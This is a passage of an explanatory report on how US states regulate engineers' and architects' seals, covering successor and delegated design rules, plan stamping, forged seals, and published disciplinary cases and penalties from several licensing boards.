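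Before sealing anything, the successor must notify the original engineer, or whoever has succeeded to that engineer's interests, by certified letter or another verifiable method, but does not need permission. The successor must also have documents showing the calculations, site visits, research and similar work, and must produce them on demand. The successor does not have to redraw the plans, but the records must show that he or she has "rethought and reworked the entire design process". Finally, the successor replaces the original engineer's title block, seal and signature with his or her own.

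The statute then releases the original engineer from professional responsibility and civil liability for the work that the successor has assumed. If the building fails because of a mistake in the original design, the owner must seek compensation from the successor. This liability gives the successor a reason to rework the design properly, in addition to the risk of discipline by the board.

An earlier version of the rule, *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As His Own the Work* in the Florida Administrative Code, required evidence that the successor had "in fact recreated all the work". The code's rule for architects, *Procedures for a Successor Architect Adopting as His Own the Work*, still had that wording in September 2024. The engineers' statute now refers to being able to re-create the work, which sounds much easier to satisfy. In practice the change may be small,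 because an engineer who was able to redo the calculations but didn't would have no records of reworking the design.

Florida's statute defines a successor engineer as one who uses or relies on the "work, findings, or recommendations" of the engineer who previously sealed the documents. Read broadly, that would include every structural engineer who designs a foundation from a geotechnical engineer's sealed soil report, which is ordinary practice. The rule therefore excludes soil reports, surveys and other supporting work that the engineer relies on but does not adopt as his or her own.

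Oklahoma Administrative Rules' *Use of seal* applies the same procedure when the engineer in responsible charge is unavailable to finish the work, when a job adapts a standard design to a new site, and when an engineer from another jurisdiction has sealed the plans. In each case the successor engineer takes responsible charge and has the burden of showing that he or she did so properly. The successor need not redo the drafting if the drawings accurately reflect his or her professional work.

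The Oklahoma rule also forbids unlicensed people from doing engineering work in the state and having a licensee seal it afterwards. Florida's procedure likewise starts with documents that an engineer has already sealed. Neither procedure helps an engineer who wants to adopt a design that never had a licensed author. The Missouri court made a similar distinction in *Bird*.

### Delegated design

In delegated design, another engineer designs and seals one part of the project. The engineer of record makes sure that part fits the project but does not adopt the work. Most of the requirements therefore concern what the two engineers tell each other in writing.

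For example, the designers of an office building in New York might leave the design of a prefabricated steel staircase to the contractor's supplier. Rule 29.3 lets them do this only for components ancillary to the main components of the project. They have to specify in writing every parameter the staircase must satisfy, such as its loads, its dimensions and where it may rest on the building's frame. The supplier's designer must be licensed or otherwise legally authorised to do the work, and must sign and certify the design.

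Certification here means a written statement in which the licensee takes responsibility for the work and states that it meets the specifications, the codes and prevailing standards of practice. The department's guidance on design delegation for engineers and for architects adds that the construction contract must specify how the designer will certify the work. When the staircase design comes back, the building's designers must decide, again in writing, whether it meets their specifications and will work as part of the whole building.

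Florida's procedure dates from 1993 and is shorter. Under Florida Administrative Code's *Request for and Review of Delegated Engineering Documents*, the engineer of record must put the engineering requirements in writing and review what comes back. The Florida Administrative Code lists what this review has to confirm:

- An engineer prepared the documents.
- The documents meet the written criteria and the intent of the engineer of record.
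- The effect of the delegated work on the overall project generally conforms with that intent.

Neither state requires the engineer of record to recalculate the delegated component. That is reasonable because another licensee has taken responsibility for it, but it leaves a risk where the component meets the rest of the structure. Requiring written parameters and a sealed component design would have made the misunderstanding over the Hyatt Regency connections much less likely to last, because someone would have noticed that the fabricator had sent no sealed design for them.

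### Standard plans on a new site

Companies that build the same structure in many places usually already have a complete design, but the engineer who sealed it often has no licence in the next state where they build. The local engineer's job is to adapt the design to the site and take responsibility for it there.

*Prototypical Projects*, a rule in the Mississippi Administrative Code, sets four conditions for a local engineer who adapts another engineer's design. The local engineer must get the original engineer's written permission and document every change. Both engineers must sign, seal and date each sheet. The local engineer must also certify on each sheet that he or she has reviewed it closely enough to take full responsibility for it and to be sure that it meets the code and fits with the other documents. Each sheet therefore shows who designed the building and who adapted it, whereas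 Florida's successor procedure removes the original engineer's name.

The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Projects Based on Previously Sealed Project Documents* covers designs by architects and engineers licensed elsewhere. A Nebraska licensee must get the original designer's consent or, if they cannot reasonably do so, provide a written explanation. The documents must include appropriate revisions for the site and local climate. The licensee must review them for zoning and code compliance and accept full responsibility for the revised documents.

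New York uses the written evaluation for a franchise's standard restaurant, and the engineer has the same duty to make the plans site-specific. States with other procedures differ mainly in how much engineering they expect. Nebraska focuses on what changes from site to site. Mississippi expects a review of the whole design but does not specify any recalculation. Oklahoma would require an engineer adapting the same restaurant to show responsible charge of the work, which is probably the heaviest burden of the three.

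### Offences that resemble plan stamping

Boards also discipline several other kinds of seal misuse, and one set of drawings can involve more than one. These kinds differ in whose seal is on the document, who did the work and what the person who applied the seal did wrong.

| Offence | Whose seal | Who did the work | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan stamping | The licensee's own | Someone the licensee did not direct | The licensee did not supervise, rework or review it as the state requires |
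| Forged seal | Another person's | Often someone with no licence | The seal's owner never applied it |
| Sealing outside one's competence | The licensee's own | Possibly the licensee | The licensee was not qualified in that field |
| Sealing on a lapsed licence | The engineer's own | Possibly the engineer | The engineer had no current licence |
| Helping an unlicensed person practise | The licensee's own, or none | Someone without a required licence | The licensee helped that person avoid the law |
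| Negligent design | The licensee's own | The licensee or supervised staff | The licensee did not take proper care |

Engineers can commit an offence by sealing designs they prepared themselves if the work is outside their competence. Section 471.025 of the Florida Statutes forbids licensees to seal work beyond their profession or specialty. The state's sealing rule, *Seals* in the Florida Administrative Code, requires both responsible charge of the document's preparation and expertise in the discipline, so a civil engineer who closely directed the design of an electrical system would meet only the first requirement.

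A lapsed licence is simpler, because the board only has to compare two dates. Florida makes it unlawful to seal a document with an expired, suspended or revoked licence, and engineers must surrender their seal within 30 days of a suspension or revocation. In Hawaii, using an expired, suspended or revoked licence can bring a fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both.

The offence that overlaps most with plan stamping is helping an unlicensed person practise. Hawaii lists this as a separate ground for discipline, and a licensee can commit it without sealing anything, for example by letting an unlicensed designer advertise under the licensee's name. If the licensee seals the designer's drawings without supervising their preparation or reworking them, the board can pursue both offences.

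Negligence differs from plan stamping because the engineer may have directed the work properly and still got it wrong. To decide a negligence case, a board has to judge the engineering itself rather than how the plans came to be sealed. In 2025 a panel of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer charged with negligence and recommended a $5,000 fine, $3,537.90 in costs, a reprimand and an appearance before the board to explain what had happened.

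### Forged seals

The engineer named on a forged seal usually knows nothing about it, and may be dead.

In 2025 the Florida board filed a 724-count complaint accusing Enrique Fernandez Jr. of using the seal and signature of his father, an engineer who died in 2018. ENR's *Florida Board* reports that he also allegedly renewed his father's credentials and redirected the contact information to himself, so the licence still looked valid. The documents were mostly inspection reports for projects in Miami-Dade and Broward counties, including a nine-storey apartment building. The inspections covered plumbing, electrical and mechanical systems, not structure, and licensed engineers who repeated them found no safety hazards.

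Fernandez denied the allegations and said that the board had the wrong man, according to Local 10 News' *Unlicensed engineer faces millions in fines after Local 10 investigation* (2025). The board sought up to $5,000 per count, or about $3.6 million in total. In June 2025 the case was still pending and he faced no criminal charge, although the board had referred the matter to law enforcement. ENR noted that even if the board won the full amount, the state might collect little of it because he might be unable to pay.

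Smaller forgery cases in Florida have ended quickly. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Cesar Jofre* (2024) imposed a $75,000 fine, the maximum of $5,000 per count, for 15 counts of forging the signatures and using the seals of two dead engineers. In March 2026 the board filed two more orders, each with a $5,000 fine. *Final Order Carlos Blanco* (2026) concerned a dead engineer's seal, and *Final Order James E. Taylor* (2026) concerned a living engineer's seal on plans filed with the city of Palm Bay.

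The same month's *Final Order Jose E. Perez* (2026) concerned forged design documents for a building in North Bay Village. According to the full text of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order* (2026), the board decided the case without hearing from the respondent. The Postal Service returned the complaint as undeliverable, so the prosecutor published a notice on a state website for four weeks, and nobody replied. Under Florida law the board could treat that silence as an admission of the facts, and it imposed a $5,000 fine and $68.25 in costs. The negligence case cost more than fifty times as much to investigate and prosecute, probably in part because proving that an engineer did not sign a drawing does not require an expert in structural design.

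A board cannot revoke the licence of a forger who has none, so Florida has raised its fines for repeated unlicensed practice. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2026), a second violation now brings a $10,000 fine, and the amount rises with each further violation to $25,000 for the fifth and any later ones. The Florida Engineering Society, which lobbied for the bill, reports in *Bill Cracking Down on Unlicensed Engineering Activity in Florida Becomes Law* (2026) that the new fines took effect on 1 July 2026.

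In 2026 the Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects removed individual licence numbers from its public lookup page to make forgery harder. People had used published licence information to create or misuse seals, particularly through online freelance marketplaces. *Individual License Numbers Removed from Licensee Lookup* invites anyone who needs to verify a number to contact the board's staff. The change removes a convenient source for forgers, but it also makes checking slower for building officials. It would not have stopped a forger who already had a relative's or colleague's number.

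Licensed engineers can be involved in forgery too. *The Nevada Connection* (2021) published a settlement from that year between the state's board and an engineer, Lazell Preator. His firm had commissioned two legal descriptions, which define a piece of land's boundaries in words, from a licensed surveyor. The firm had not paid, so the surveyor had neither finished nor signed them. The city of Henderson nevertheless received signed and dated copies from Preator in December 2017. The surveyor found them by chance on the city's website in August 2019.

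Preator denied forging the signature and blamed a third party he said he had relied on to obtain it, but he could not provide evidence that this person existed. In 2018 he had given the same explanation for a set of plans with the forged signatures of two Las Vegas building officials, one of whose names was misspelled. That case ended in a year's probation and an assignment to write a paper on responsible charge. The Henderson documents were submitted before that settlement, so they do not show that he offended again after completing probation.

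Preator admitted misconduct in the 2021 settlement and accepted responsibility for the documents he submitted. The settlement also resolved a client's complaint about work he had not delivered. The board imposed a 36-month suspension, stayed it in favour of probation, and fined him $5,000. The Henderson documents were almost the opposite of plan stamping, because the surveyor had done the work himself but the signature was false.

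### Should review after the fact be enough?

NSPE requires an engineer to be involved from conception to completion. New York and the successor-engineer states accept an engineer who joins later, under certain conditions, and they have good practical reasons. If only the engineer who directed a design from the start could seal it, the owner of a half-finished project would have to start over when that engineer died, and a franchise would need a new design in every state for a building that already stands in several others. Redoing the design would add little safety if the original engineer was competent.

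A second engineer may also find mistakes that the first one missed. At the Hyatt Regency, the firm that designed the atrium also checked it after its roof collapsed. An independent engineer who had to rework the connections would have had a fair chance of finding that they were too weak.

Documented review also leaves clearer evidence than supervision does. To prove that an engineer did not direct a design, an investigator may have to reconstruct months of conversations and marked-up drafts. Reilly's case depended mostly on comparing the date, seal and names on one evaluation with the drawings it was supposed to cover.

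The argument for early involvement is that finished drawings show the beam the designer chose, but not necessarily the loads the designer forgot. A reviewer can check the designer's calculations and confirm the arithmetic without noticing that the weight of a rooftop tank is missing. An engineer who settles the loads before anyone chooses a beam is better placed to catch the omission.

Timing also affects the engineer's independence. By the time a reviewer sees a complete design, the client may have paid for it and want a permit the same week. Asking for a different foundation then means the client must pay for much of the design twice, while the same request at the beginning costs almost nothing. A reviewer who depends on the client for the fee is therefore tempted to accept a doubtful design.

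Allowing engineers to seal work after reviewing it could also let unlicensed people run design businesses and buy a seal at the end. Oklahoma bars this. New York's rule does not authorise it, though the guidelines accept plans that unlicensed owners drew for their own buildings. Utah's statute, as published on Counsel Stack, is more permissive. It lets an engineer seal plans by a person exempt from licensing after thoroughly reviewing them for compliance with the law and professional standards and making any necessary corrections. It does not require a written evaluation, although the licensing authorities can add requirements by rule.

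The strength of these arguments depends considerably on whether the first designer was licensed. When a Mississippi engineer adapts another engineer's standard plan, a licensed engineer has been responsible for the design from the beginning, and the review adds a second check. A Utah engineer who seals an exempt designer's plans may be the only engineer who ever looks at them, so the case for accepting review is much weaker unless the reviewer does more of the engineering.

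Florida's successor rule and Hawaii's recalculation option come close to answering the objection about missing loads, because an engineer who reworks a design from its starting assumptions has to ask what the loads are. But adopting a design this way takes nearly as much engineering as producing one, and saves mainly the drafting. This effort is useful because it limits how many designs one engineer can adopt in a week.

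New York's standard of a thorough review is less demanding and harder to enforce. One engineer could spend an hour on a set of house plans and another could spend a week, and their written evaluations could cover the same items. The board can spot a missing seal or an impossible date without engineering expertise, but it would need another engineer to go through the design again to find out whether a complete evaluation reflects a careful review. Written evaluations are therefore likely to help the board catch engineers who did not review the plans much more reliably than those who reviewed them too quickly.

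## What licensing boards have found and what penalties they imposed

Licensing boards rarely discipline anyone for plan stamping. Three state boards have published lists covering different periods between 2020 and 2026, with a total of 117 entries. Six entries, all from Texas, record that a licensee sealed work he did not supervise, and three of those repeat a finding that another state had already made. The fines were small, but two of the suspensions were long.

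### Three boards' lists

Texas publishes the most detailed lists of the three. After each quarterly meeting, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors issues a document with a paragraph on each person or firm it has sanctioned, giving the violation, the rules broken and the penalty. Eleven of these documents cover the meetings from February 2024 through August 2026, starting with *February 15, 2024, Board Meeting Disciplinary & Administrative Actions* (2024).

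Together they contain 65 entries, of which 28 concern engineers and 21 concern land surveyors, whom the same board licenses. The other 16 concern people and firms, most of whom practised without a licence or registration or used somebody else's seal.

Six entries count as unsupervised sealing, meaning the board recorded that the licensee sealed work he had neither done nor supervised. They cover four engineers and two surveyors. The four engineers are a seventh of all the engineers on the lists but a tiny fraction of the profession, since the board processed more than 5,000 applications for engineering licences in fiscal year 2025 alone, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Minutes* (2025) for November.

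By the same rule, the Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* contains no clear case of plan stamping among its 22 entries under the years 2023 to 2026. Twelve concern continuing education, six engineers who sealed work on a lapsed licence, two people who used an engineer's stamp without permission, and one the standard of care. The remaining entry is a $5,000 fine, the largest of the 22, for "signing and sealing ( X) projects". It gives no reason, and the X looks like an unfilled placeholder. The engineer may have had a lapsed licence, like several others on the list, or may have sealed work without supervising it. The 50 older entries, going back to 2012, contain no clear case either.

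The Oregon State Board of Examiners for Engineering and Land Surveying's *Disciplinary Actions* includes 30 orders from March 2020 to November 2024, and none is for sealing unsupervised work. But 13 of them penalise people for failing to tell Oregon that another state had disciplined them. The summaries leave out what those people had done in the other state, so some of the cases could have involved plan stamping.

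| State | Period | Entries | Unsupervised sealing | Other entries include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | February 2024 to August 2026 | 65 | 6 | 13 based on another state's discipline; 9 for using a seal without its owner's permission |
| Maryland | Listed under 2023 to 2026 | 22 | 0 | 12 for continuing education; 6 for sealing on a lapsed licence |
| Oregon | March 2020 to November 2024 | 30 | 0 | 13 for not reporting another state's discipline |

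The counting rule depends on how each board words its summaries, so it can miss plan stamping that a board punished under another name. The Texas lists for May 2024, August 2025 and November 2025 include two more engineers and two more surveyors who had helped unlicensed people or firms to practise. A licensee can do that by sealing an unlicensed person's drawings, but the board did not record that any of the four had done so, and one of the engineers had failed to seal the final version of his own work. Including all four would raise the Texas count from six to ten.

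Entries also differ in how much conduct they cover. In February 2025 the Texas board combined four cases against one surveyor into a single entry, with a $13,500 fine and a four-year probated suspension, which lets the licensee keep practising on conditions, much like a stayed suspension. In a count of entries, that surveyor therefore counts the same as an engineer who sealed one letter. Adding the states' lists together can also count the same conduct more than once, because an engineer licensed in several states can appear on several lists for the same drawings.

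### The penalties in Texas

The six Texas cases ended as follows:

| Licensee | Profession | Another state acted first | Sanction | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizondo | Surveyor | No | Five-year probated suspension; ethics course | $4,500 |
| Bingham | Engineer | Yes | One-year probated suspension | None |
| Gardina | Engineer | Yes | Reprimand | None |
| Kohl | Engineer | Yes | Reprimand; ethics course | None |
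| Fussell | Surveyor | No | Reprimand | $1,000 |
| Franquiz | Engineer | No | Two-year suspension, one year of it active; ethics course | $2,000 |

Half of the licensees paid no fine, and the others paid between $1,000 and $4,500. Texas fined the three licensees whose cases began there but not the three whom another state had already disciplined.

The board treated other offences the same way. Another state had already disciplined 12 of the 28 engineers on the Texas lists. Ten of them received reprimands, two received one-year probated suspensions, and none paid a fine in Texas. NCEES's example of an engineer who feared a $1,000 fine in each of 16 states is therefore not typical of Texas. A second state may still penalise an engineer for not reporting the first penalty. Oregon's 13 fines for this range from $100 to $1,000, with a median of $1,000.

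Franquiz's penalty was more serious than a $2,000 fine, because he also received an active suspension, which bars a licensee from practising at all. Only one other entry among the 65 from Texas includes an active suspension, for an engineer who made fraudulent or deceitful written statements. Two more engineers lost their licences automatically when courts sent them to prison for felonies. Franquiz's order also covers sealing without an active licence and helping unlicensed people to practise, so it is impossible to tell how much of his penalty was for the unsupervised work.

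Fines are a poor guide to how seriously the Texas board takes an offence. The nine people and firms that used seals without permission paid between $500 and $6,000, with a median of $3,000. An engineer who falsely claimed 15 hours of continuing education and did not answer the board's letters paid $3,250, more than Franquiz, but his one-year suspension was probated, so he could go on working.

Fines also do not reliably rise with the number of documents. Maryland fined engineers with lapsed licences $300 for sealing one project and $600 for two, but only $1,700 for fifteen, or about $113 each. Oregon fined one person $7,000 for seven projects on an expired licence and another $1,000 for stamping drawings for 26 projects without a licence, or about $38 each. The boards could easily count the projects in these cases, but in plan stamping cases a board may not know how many there were. The six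 Texas entries do not give a number of projects.

### How licensees came to seal the work

The need for a stamp often arises when someone applies for a permit. In 2016 a client in Inglewood, California, had 11 sheets of drawings from an unlicensed company, Permit My Property. The city withheld the permit, partly because a licensed engineer or architect had to sign the plans. The California Architects Board's *Enforcement Actions* records a $2,500 fine for the company's owner. The client's cheapest way to get the permit would have been to find a licensee willing to sign the finished drawings.

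The California Architects Board's *Enforcement Actions* page, for names beginning with D, summarises the accusation against Jerry Dohn, an architect in Indio. In June 2021 a client who wanted to convert a warehouse in Cathedral City into a cannabis cultivation plant hired Dohn and the firm where he worked, South West Concepts. An unlicensed designer had already drawn the plans, and Dohn agreed in a written contract to review, stamp and sign them for $5,000. The plans he stamped were dated 1 June, about three weeks before the client hired him, and still had the designer's logo in the title block. Dohn had no affiliation with the designer and had not controlled or directed the work.

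The firm submitted the plans in October, and the city sent back corrections. In November the firm told the client that making the remaining corrections would take two to three months and cost another $30,000 to $40,000. It explained that it had not designed the project, "so we need to learn the project thoroughly". This was close to an admission that the architect had not been in responsible control of the plans, because otherwise he would already have known the project when he stamped them. The estimate was six to eight times the $5,000 price of the review and stamp. Some of it would have paid for the corrections themselves, but the gap still suggests that the firm had done little work for the $5,000.

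The firm then argued that its contract covered only review and stamping, and it gave no refund. Dohn settled with the board, which revoked his licence from July 2024 but stayed the revocation, suspended him for 30 days and put him on probation for five years. His penalty was not for the stamp alone, because the accusation also alleged a defective contract, wilful misconduct and aiding unlawful practice.

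Mingqiao Zhu, an engineer licensed in Oklahoma and Nevada, had a longer relationship with the people who asked for his seal. On 7 September 2017 he was asked to stamp a cover letter and drawings for a timber-frame project at the Oklahoma City Zoo. He digitally signed the cover sheet of the structural calculations that day and sealed it the next. The calculations also bore the name of Stephen P. Maslan & Co., a firm not authorised to practise engineering in Oklahoma.

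The Nevada Connection (2019), the Nevada board's newsletter, lists four earlier projects that Zhu sealed for the same firm between March 2015 and March 2017, at the request of Maslan or one of his employees. For one of them, a house, he sealed the architectural drawings as well as the structural design and calculations. In a consent order with the Oklahoma board, Zhu agreed that he had not directly controlled or personally supervised the work on any of the five projects, and that he knew or should have known that the firm had no authority to practise.

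Signing a design on the day of the request does not prove plan stamping, because an engineer who had directed the work for months might also sign within hours of being asked. In Zhu's case, the calculations were evidently finished when the request came, and they had another firm's name on them. The Oklahoma board did not have to prove that this was plan stamping, because Zhu conceded it.

The person behind those designs may have been a trained engineer. In 2013 the Maryland Department of Labor recorded that its board had put an engineer named Stephen P. Maslan on probation for as long as his Kansas licence was on probation. If he is the same man, Zhu was sealing the work of a firm whose head had held licences elsewhere, which is less alarming than sealing an amateur's drawings. The outcome would have been the same, because neither Maslan nor his firm had a valid Oklahoma certificate.

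The Texas board found in February 2024 that Enrique Elizondo, a San Antonio surveyor, had also signed and sealed surveys by two unlicensed people he did not supervise. It described this as a scheme to evade the surveying law. His five-year suspension is the longest on the Texas lists, but it was fully probated, whereas Franquiz had an active suspension.

According to the Texas board's November 2024 list, another state disciplined Michael Gardina, an engineer in Charlotte, North Carolina, for sealing inadequate plans that he had not supervised and for using a facsimile signature. He also lacked adequate technical knowledge of the software behind a design in post-tensioned concrete, which workers strengthen by tightening steel cables after the concrete has hardened. The board listed this separately from the missing supervision, which makes sense because engineers must both understand a design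 and direct it.

An architect can also be disciplined for allowing others to misuse his name, even if he seals nothing. Kevin Stong, a semi-retired California architect, was the only architect associated with the firm Q-Architecture. Its principal, a licensed engineer, put Stong's architect's licence number in her signature block on a contract for a house in San Francisco. Stong told the board that he knew nothing about the project. Because he was the firm's only architect, the California Architects Board held him responsible for general oversight of its services, and in 2022 he paid a $500 fine for allowing the misuse of his name. Several California architects have paid the same amount for false statements about continuing education on a licence renewal form.

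In the Zhu and Dohn cases, the published evidence that the engineers had not supervised the work came mostly from paperwork. An investigator could compare the dates on the plans and the contract, check the name in the title block, and read the emails. The Texas board published its conclusions about Franquiz and Elizondo but not the evidence behind them.

### How the boards found out

Dohn's client probably filed the complaint against him. The board did not name the complainant publicly, but its account describes the dispute over the corrections in detail, including what the firm emailed the client. If the city had approved the plans on the first submission, the client would have gotten a permit for about $5,000 and would have had little reason to complain.

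Cathedral City's reviewers had sent back more than one round of corrections by then, but the published account does not mention them objecting to the stamp, which was genuine. Building departments are better at catching false stamps. In Napa County, a man submitted 40 pages of plans for a winery, and reviewers noted in their comments that they could not find a valid licence for him. He had invented a licence number and added a real architect's name and number without that architect's knowledge. The California Architects Board fined him $20,000. An online search exposed him, but the same search would have shown that Dohn was a licensed architect.

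Many cases begin with discipline by another board. Zhu himself told Nevada about the Oklahoma order, and Nevada could discipline him because its own law forbids the same conduct. It suspended his licence for 18 months but stayed the suspension and put him on probation, with no fine or costs. He had to report his Nevada work every two months, even if he had done none, and enclose the contract and supporting documents for any work.

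Of the 12 engineers on the Texas lists whom another state had already disciplined, eight had failed to notify Texas properly and promptly. The board must have learned about at least some of them another way, most likely through NCEES's shared database. Two of the eight received probated suspensions, while the four who were not charged with failing to notify Texas received only reprimands. Texas may be slightly more lenient with engineers who report, but the two suspended engineers also had serious faults in their technical work, so these cases don't show whether reporting made a difference.

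It is harder to trace how the first state to discipline an engineer found out. The published accounts do not explain how Oklahoma learned about Zhu, who had been sealing the firm's work for two and a half years by the time of the zoo project. The Texas entries for the three engineers whom another state had disciplined first all mention poor technical work as well as improper sealing. Gardina's plans were inadequate, Eric Kohl's report was deficient, and Franklin Bingham had not applied appropriate technical knowledge and skill in a report that carried his seal.

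This pattern has two plausible explanations. Engineers may miss mistakes they would have caught by supervising the design, so the work they seal is worse. Or their work may be no worse on average, and boards mostly hear about the bad designs because those cause trouble for a client or a reviewer. Both are probably true to some extent. Separating them would require examining improperly sealed designs that nobody had complained about, and disciplinary lists do not include any.

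Boards find other violations through audits. The single Texas entry for August 2026 concerns an engineer who did not answer the board's questions during an audit of her continuing education. Continuing education also accounts for more than half of Maryland's recent entries. Auditing it takes little work, since the board asks for certificates and adds up the hours. To audit sealed drawings in a comparable way, a board would have to ask each engineer for calculations, drafts and messages, and then read them. None of the published entries from Texas, Maryland or Oregon mentions such an audit.

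### What the published cases leave out

Most cases end in settlements, which can reveal very little. The published account of Zhu's case gives dates, projects and the firm's name, but the Texas entry for Franquiz consists almost entirely of the wording of the rules he broke. It omits what the work was, who did it, how many documents he sealed and whether anyone built from them. The entry shows that the board considered his conduct serious, but not how it compares with Zhu's five projects.

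Some sanctions do not appear on the Texas lists. On 20 November 2025 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors approved six orders, all of which are on that day's published list. It also approved two informal reprimands, which are missing from the list and identified in the minutes only by case number. In a single vote on routine business, the board also accepted reports on dismissed cases, cases in which the violation had ended, and cases of voluntary compliance. A plan stamping complaint could end in any of these groups without the public learning the engineer's name.

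Texas's case numbers give a rough idea of how much this might matter. The board seems to number its cases in one sequence, because neighbouring numbers have different letter prefixes. Only 15 of the 500 numbers from 42400 to 42899 appear on the eleven lists, so if there is a single sequence, about 97 percent of those cases have not led to a published order. Some may still be open, and others may have had nothing to do with sealing or even with complaints. But the published entries are clearly a small selection of the board's work, and the public cannot see how the board made most of that selection.

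Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The first three Texas lists of 2024 contain 26 entries, the first three of 2025 contain 21, and the first three of 2026 contain nine, none of them for unsupervised sealing. Engineers might have become more careful, but the count also depends on the number of investigators, and in November 2025 the board's enforcement director reported that his department was still trying to fill vacant positions. Discipline can also come years after the conduct. Dohn's order took effect about three years after the client hired him, and Nevada disciplined Zhu more than three and a half years after the first of the five seals. Someone who began stamping plans without supervising the work in 2025 might not appear on any list until 2028 or later.

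The largest gap is the number of improper seals that nobody reports. If one improper seal in 100 led to a complaint, and half of those complaints ended in a published order, the three Texas cases that did not come from another state would represent about 600 improper seals. If one in ten led to a complaint, they would represent about 60. Both complaint rates are invented, and the published lists don't show which is closer to the truth.

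A low count could therefore mean that plan stamping is rare, because engineers are unwilling to risk licences they spent years earning for a few thousand dollars. It could also mean that the practice is fairly common but seldom noticed, because the client has the permit, the engineer has the fee, and nobody else has a reason to ask questions if the building is sound. Dohn's contract is some evidence for the second possibility. Neither he nor his firm seems to have thought they needed to disguise the service, and it became a disciplinary matter only after the client had paid and still had no permit.

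A board could estimate how often engineers improperly seal plans by choosing sealed projects at random from building department files and asking each engineer for records of their involvement. Engineers in states such as North Carolina and New Jersey already have to keep those records. If all the engineers in a sample of 200 projects could show responsible charge, the true rate of improper sealing would probably be below about 1.5 percent. If 20 could not, it would probably be between 6 and 15 percent. The estimate would be too low if some engineers invented records after the board contacted them, and too high if some who had supervised the work had lost their records.

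## Engineers who sealed large volumes of similar plans

The rules on responsible charge set no limit on how many designs one engineer may seal, and some trades rely on this. An engineer can seal roof trusses for hundreds of houses, or solar plans for roofs he has never seen, because the designs are so similar that software or a drafter can do most of the design work. In New York City, engineers and architects can certify their own plans, and the city then issues a permit without fully examining the plans. These arrangements all save a lot of time, but they differ in who would notice a mistake.

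### Roof trusses

A roof truss is a triangular frame of small timbers joined by toothed steel plates. Factories build trusses to order. The designer of the house specifies the shape of the roof and the loads it must carry. A factory technician, who usually has no engineering licence, enters these into design software, typically supplied by the company that sells the factory its steel plates. The software calculates the force in each timber, checks the timbers and joints against the industry's design standard, and produces a drawing of each different truss.

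The engineer who seals truss drawings often works for the plate company and may never speak to the builder. Repeating the software's arithmetic by hand would add little, so the useful check is whether the spans, supports and loads make sense, with more attention to unusual trusses. The International Building Code, the model code that most states adapt, allows a single sealed cover sheet listing all the trusses in place of a seal on every drawing. In a hypothetical case where each house needs 20 different trusses, an engineer who sealed the trusses for ten houses in a day would take responsibility for 200 designs with ten seals. The number of seals can therefore greatly understate the amount of engineering behind them.

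The seal covers each truss only as a single component under the loads shown on its drawing. As in other delegated design, the building's designer is still responsible for whether those loads are right for the site, how the builder braces the trusses against one another, and whether the walls can hold them up. If the California family's trusses rested on the beam over their glass opening, the truss drawings would give the force at each support, and the beam's engineer would have to make sure the beam could carry it.

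The model code also calls for either an outside agency to check a truss factory's quality control or an inspection of the trusses themselves. Inspectors can find poor lumber or a misplaced plate. But they compare the truss with its drawing, so they would pass a well-made truss that the technician had designed for too little snow.

This process is hard to reconcile with the NSPE's view that the engineer must be involved from conception to completion, since the engineer may not see a truss until the software has finished designing it. The best defence is that engineers made the important decisions earlier, when they chose the method of analysis and set the limits within which the technician can work. That defence is fairly strong for an engineer who helped set those limits, or at least knows them well, but much weaker for one who knows only that the program reported no errors.

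### Home solar and the Hakhamaneshi case

For a home solar system, the installer usually measures and photographs the roof. A drafter arranges the panels and their mounting rails on a plan, and an engineer seals the plan or a statement that the roof can carry the extra load. The equipment is much the same from house to house, but the roofs vary. The engineer has to judge a structure that somebody else built, perhaps decades ago, and whose framing may be visible only from the attic.

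In 2024 Minnesota disciplined a Californian engineer, Manouchehr Hakhamaneshi, over one of these plans. The facts come from the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design's *Stipulation and Consent Order*. A contractor hired him in 2022 to prepare engineering plans for solar panels on a Minnesota house. He did not visit the house and worked only from photographs the contractor had taken. He signed the plans electronically on 1 September 2022, and the contractor began installing the rails in early November.

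Soon afterwards the owner reported wet insulation in the attic, which followed the contractor's drilling through the roof. The owner then had a licensed Minnesota engineer investigate, and that engineer's report of March 2023 found several faults in the plans:

- They described the roof as built with trusses, when it had 2x4 rafters.
- They gave no sign that anyone had analysed whether the existing roof could support the weight of the panels and the wind loads on them.
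- One diagram showed an 18-inch clear strip along the ridge and other edges of the roof, a setback for fire safety. The panels covered 704 of the roof's 1,099 square feet, or 64 percent. Above 33 percent, the state's residential code requires at least 36 inches on both sides of a horizontal ridge.

Hakhamaneshi told the board that his firm had checked the photographs against the drawings for discrepancies, then produced the drawings and calculations and emailed them back "like we normally do for all of our projects".

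A visit to the attic would probably have revealed the rafters, but he said that the photographs showed the roof framing, so a careful look at them might have been enough. He could have found the setback error without leaving the office, by dividing one area shown on the plans by the other. His check was also too limited, because photographs can match a drawing without showing that the roof is strong enough.

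The board found that his substandard work had damaged the house, but did not explain how in its order. This is the weakest part of the case against him, because a narrow setback or a missing load calculation would not by itself let water in. The plans were clearly faulty, whether or not the faults caused the leak.

Hakhamaneshi agreed to a $7,000 penalty, a reprimand and two hours of ethics training. The board also revoked his licence but stayed the revocation. The stay ends automatically if California lifts its own similar stay, and the revocation is cancelled if he completes his probation there. The penalty is larger than any fine Texas imposed for unsupervised sealing, although Minnesota did not accuse him of that. His own firm had made the drawings and calculations, so the case illustrates what engineers can miss when the work is remote and routine.

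The earlier California case, which did not involve solar panels, was closer to plan stamping. The California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Accusation*, from April 2023, concerns a workshop on a steep site in La Habra Heights. In April 2020 the homeowner advertised for an engineer on the freelancing website Upwork and hired a firm whose owner had no California licence. The firm designed the project, and the plans that went to the city in June had Hakhamaneshi's seal on them. He signed an agreement to act as the firm's supervising engineer in August, so the contract came after the stamped plans, as it had with the architect Dohn.

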